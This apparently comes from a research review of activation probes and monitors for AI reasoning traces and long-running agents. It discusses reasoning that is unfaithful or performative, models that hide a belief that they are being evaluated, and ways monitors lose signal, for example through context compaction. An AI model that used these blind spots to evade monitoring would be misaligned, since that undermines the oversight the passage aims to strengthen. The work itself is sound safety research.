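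The written steps may also differ from what the model has internally concluded. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) checks for this at the end of each step by converting the activations into probabilities for the next word. It uses the probability of the correct answer as a sign of whether the model has already settled on it, and compares that with what the text has revealed so far. The two don't always match, so the paper calls written reasoning an imperfect channel for oversight. The method is only a proxy, since a model could represent an answer before settling on it.

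A long solution to a hard problem is still worth reading, because it probably contains steps the model needed. But finding no bad motive in the text is much weaker evidence that the model had none.

### Sentences that later text attends to

A long trace might have a few positions that matter more than the rest. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar et al., 2025) looked for them in 20 traces from DeepSeek's R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, one correct and one incorrect for each of ten mathematics problems that the model solved 25% to 75% of the time. The traces averaged 144 sentences and about 4,200 tokens.

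They measured a sentence's importance mainly by resampling. They generated 100 continuations from just before the sentence and 100 from just after it, and discarded those in the first group that began with much the same sentence. The more the final answers differed between the groups, the more important the sentence. Sentences that set out a plan or expressed doubt, including those that backtracked, scored higher than sentences that recalled facts or did calculations.

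In one problem, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. Its initial reasoning led towards 20, because each base-16 digit corresponds to four binary digits, but the leading zero doesn't count, so the answer is 19. The chance of a correct answer fell from sentence 6 to sentence 12, then rose sharply at sentence 13, where the model decided to convert the number to decimal first. Making the model answer immediately after each sentence doesn't reveal this rise, because at sentence 13 it had chosen a better method but hadn't yet used it.

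Bogdan and colleagues also found "receiver heads", which concentrate their attention on a few earlier sentences. For each sentence, they averaged the attention it got from sentences at least four places later. Heads with the most concentrated attention in one half of the problems tended to have it in the other half too (r = 0.67). Receiver heads mostly attended to sentences about planning, doubt or checking earlier work, and very little to calculations. Removing these heads reduced accuracy more than removing randomly chosen heads. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) used the same kind of score on a 7-billion-parameter model and again found that many influential sentences were about planning or self-reflection.

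However, the two measures agree only weakly. The rank correlation between a sentence's attention from receiver heads and its effect on later sentences was 0.22, and Bogdan and colleagues acknowledge that a sentence's place in the trace confounds the attention scores. In a third test, they blocked all attention to one sentence and measured how later ones changed. The results correlated with those from resampling at 0.20, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. We shouldn't expect these two methods to agree perfectly, because resampling includes indirect effects and blocking attention doesn't.

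Planning and backtracking sentences are reasonable places for a monitor to try a probe. But the attention score depends on later sentences, so a live monitor can't use it to decide where to read. It would have to recognise such sentences by their wording or from the activations. A feature such as deception also isn't necessarily easiest to decode at the sentences that direct the rest of a calculation, and none of these tests examined whether it is.

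### Predicting success before the reasoning starts

The end of the prompt is the earliest position that can attend to the whole question. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues, 2026) trained probes there to predict whether a model would succeed, using cross-validation to choose the layer and which of the last few chat-template tokens to probe.

The table shows their results for GPT-OSS-20B, averaged over three sets of mathematics problems. The model succeeded if the most common of its five answers was correct. The last three columns are AUROCs.

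| Reasoning level | Problems solved | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe | Words of the question only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 86.6% | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.68 |
| Medium | 91.4% | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| High | 92.0% | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.58 |

One possible explanation for the linear probe's decline is the causal mask. No reasoning exists yet at the end of the prompt, so the activations there can't depend on a mistake the model happens to make or catch 3,000 tokens later. Longer reasoning gives such events more chances to determine the answer.

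But the predictor that used only the words of the question declined nearly as much, so part of the drop is unrelated to activations. The nonlinear probe's score recovered at the high level, which suggests that some of the information was still there in a form the linear probe couldn't use. Yet when the probes predicted the share of correct answers instead of success or failure, the nonlinear probe did much worse than the linear one at the high level. On programming problems, the linear probe scored 0.71, 0.67 and 0.69, with no steady decline. I think the general trend is plausible but not established.

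Probes that read during the reasoning can do better. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.95 for predicting whether a trace is correct, and 0.79 from the first step alone, compared with 0.67 for the model's stated confidence. The paper calls the signal diagnostic rather than causal because four attempts to use it to correct errors failed. One attempt patched activations from correct traces into wrong ones, which made the output incoherent. That result is weak evidence against a causal role, because an intervention that breaks the model can't show whether the model was using the signal.

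### Finding the step that went wrong

An overall prediction of failure doesn't show where a trace went wrong. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) tried to find the earliest step responsible for a failure in transcripts of AI agents. They ran each transcript through an open model, scored the last token of every step with a linear probe, and picked the step with the highest score. The table gives the share of transcripts in which each method picked exactly the right step.

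| Method | Short transcripts (9 steps on average) | Long transcripts (29 steps) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B, best of three prompts | 14% | 7% |
| Qwen 7B, probe | 48% | 29% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, prompted | 52% | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, prompted | 46% | 39% |

The probe brings a small model's performance close to that of much larger models on short transcripts, even though the causal mask prevents it from scoring a step using later ones, where the consequences of a mistake often become obvious.

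The comparison with prompting favors the probe, though, because the probe learned from labelled transcripts and the prompted models didn't. The probe could have learned where in a transcript mistakes usually occur, or which kind of agent usually makes them. The test set was also small. Every percentage for the long transcripts is a multiple of 1/28, so 29% probably means 8 of 28 transcripts.

Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) show how much such a baseline matters in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*. They collected incorrect traces from Qwen3 4B and 8B on hard mathematics problems and divided them into steps of at least 400 tokens. At regular intervals, they had the model continue from that point several times and counted how often it reached the right answer. Some traces had almost no chance from the start, some could still have succeeded at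 every point tested, and some lost their chance at a particular step, which I call the fatal step.

Fatal steps, which the paper calls PIT steps, tend to come late, at a median of 70% of the way through a trace for the 4B model and 75% for the 8B model. A rule that always guesses the same fraction of the trace therefore does fairly well. For the 4B model, Subhnil and colleagues trained a probe to find the fatal step and tested it on 2,289 traces, counting a guess as correct if it was within two steps. None of ten training runs produced a probe that beat the rule. Averaging five probes beat it, but only with one of two ways of weighting the training data. For the 8B model, they tested a different probe, which did worse than the rule in all five runs.

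These negative results might change with cleaner labels and better probe positions. The labels come from only 4 to 16 continuations at each point, so many fatal steps may be slightly misplaced. In about half of the traces, the vector the probes used for the final step came from an earlier step.

The same study tested a probe that predicts whether the final answer is correct. The probe's AUROC was 0.81 for both models, compared with 0.78 and 0.77 for a classifier that used eleven simple text features, such as how often the model backtracked. *Hidden Error Awareness* reports a much larger advantage over a text classifier, 0.20, but such a gap depends heavily on how good the text classifier is.

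With a cutoff of 0.5, the 8B probe also missed 81% of the traces with a fatal step, compared with 47% of those that could still have succeeded. A model that follows a wrong line of reasoning to the end may look confident by then. But a differently trained probe, given the same activations, ranked the two groups in the opposite order, so the pattern depends partly on the probe.

The two studies also have different targets. Zheng and colleagues looked for a mistake that annotators could identify in the text, while a fatal step depends on what the model would have done next. If that depends on chance, no probe can determine it exactly from the text so far. Continuing the trace from several points tests it more directly but is slower. One search that did this found the fatal step to within two steps in 80% of traces, checking 6.6 points on average, but it used the same continuations that had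 defined the labels.

### When a summary replaces the context

Many agents run for so long that keeping their history takes a lot of memory and compute. One remedy is compaction, in which the model writes a summary and a new conversation starts with only the task and that summary. This discards all the old positions, along with their cached keys and values.

Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues (2026), in *You don't need long context*, tested how much compaction harms performance. They gave Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol six sets of long tasks, such as fixing software bugs, and triggered compaction at lengths from 6,000 to 36,000 tokens. Compared with keeping the full history, the change in accuracy ranged from −3.7 to +5.6 percentage points for Opus and from −3.3 to +4.4 for GPT. For each model, accuracy fell by more than 2 points in at most 5 of the 22 settings.

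With compaction after every action, Opus's score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, went from 70.0% to 70.2%, and GPT's went from 84.4% to 82.4%. The longest context in a typical task was only 7,000 to 9,000 tokens.

*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) found that each time the number of steps doubled, an agent's odds of success fell by about 36% with the full history and about 50% with a compressed one. Padding the context with extra text didn't make the decline steeper, so the number of dependent steps seems to matter more than context length. The paper warns that cutting off old context may lose more than replacing it with a summary the model writes for itself.

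When a summary replaces an agent's history, a monitor can lose much more than the agent does. A summary of 1,000 tokens carries at most 17,000 bits, while a history of 36,000 tokens takes up about 150 billion bits in the cache described earlier, at 4.2 million bits per position. The agent needs very little of that to finish its task, and the summary is meant to keep that part. If the agent suspected at step 12 that it was being tested and the summary doesn't mention it, the suspicion is absent from the new conversation unless the model forms it again. Good task accuracy is therefore not evidence that such features survive.

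Compaction does help a monitor in one way. Anything the agent carries forward has to pass through the summary, except for files and other changes it has made outside the conversation, so the summary is an obvious text to check.

A summary's activations are most informative while the model is writing it, because each token can still attend to the whole history. When the next conversation begins, the model processes the same words without that history, so their vectors can contain only what the summary and the task provide. A probe might therefore detect something the model left out of the summary, but only if it runs while the model is writing.

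Belcak and colleagues point out that a fixed-length summary must eventually lose details, such as the results of a long series of coin tosses, but that an agent could look them up if the system kept a searchable log. The same log would be useful for monitoring. Oldfield and colleagues' replay results suggest that a monitor can recover most of what it needs from the exact text, as long as the replay gives every token its original context.

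### Activation monitors at AI laboratories

Prompted language models are the main alternative to probes, but they also lose accuracy as inputs get longer. *Classifier Context Rot* (Martin and Roger) found that frontier models missed dangerous actions more often in longer transcripts.

Anthropic now treats monitors that read activations as urgent. In an update of December 2026, Lindsey writes that this is partly because written reasoning is in decline, so more of a model's thinking may not appear in its output. The interpretability team has moved away from trying to explain models completely and towards work that could improve safety within 6 to 18 months. Anthropic already runs production monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, though Lindsey writes that they aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

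*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes one such tool. One language model turns an activation into a short description, and another tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards accurate reconstruction. In a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the researchers used the descriptions to find cases where the model believed it was being evaluated but didn't say so, and they checked these findings with other methods.

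These descriptions can reveal something nobody thought to look for, whereas a probe can detect only the feature it was trained for. But training rewards descriptions for helping with reconstruction, not directly for being true. Each description also covers a single activation, so someone has to choose which positions to describe. Covering all 4,200 tokens of a typical trace from *Thought Anchors* would take 4,200 descriptions. A probe that needs little compute could run on every token and select the few worth describing.

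### Where and how often to read

A linear probe adds very little computation. Scoring a vector of 4,096 numbers takes 4,096 multiplications, while a model with 8 billion parameters needs roughly 8 billion to produce each token. False alarms are a more serious limit, because the chance of at least one grows with every reading, as it does when a probe takes the maximum over a long prompt. At a 0.1% chance per reading, independent readings at the end of each of 144 sentences would flag about 13% of harmless traces. The threshold should therefore be based on whole traces of realistic length, not single sentences.

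The last token of each step is a sensible default place for a probe to read, because it can attend to the whole step and both studies of failing steps used something close to it. Neither study varied how often the probe read. In steps of 400 tokens or more, the model could make and correct a mistake before the probe reads again. Reading the end of the prompt, before any reasoning, and the tokens of a summary as the model writes it is also useful.

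How a monitor should combine its scores depends on the feature. *ChainSearch* (2026) notes that the correctness of reasoning can change several times within one trace, as a model enters a dead end and then backtracks. A high score for a wrong answer may no longer apply 1,000 tokens later, so the latest score is usually the relevant one. In *Ulterior Motives*, however, the sign of harmful intent was strongest at the start and nearly gone by the end, so a monitor for intent should keep its highest scores, even after compaction has removed the text that produced them.
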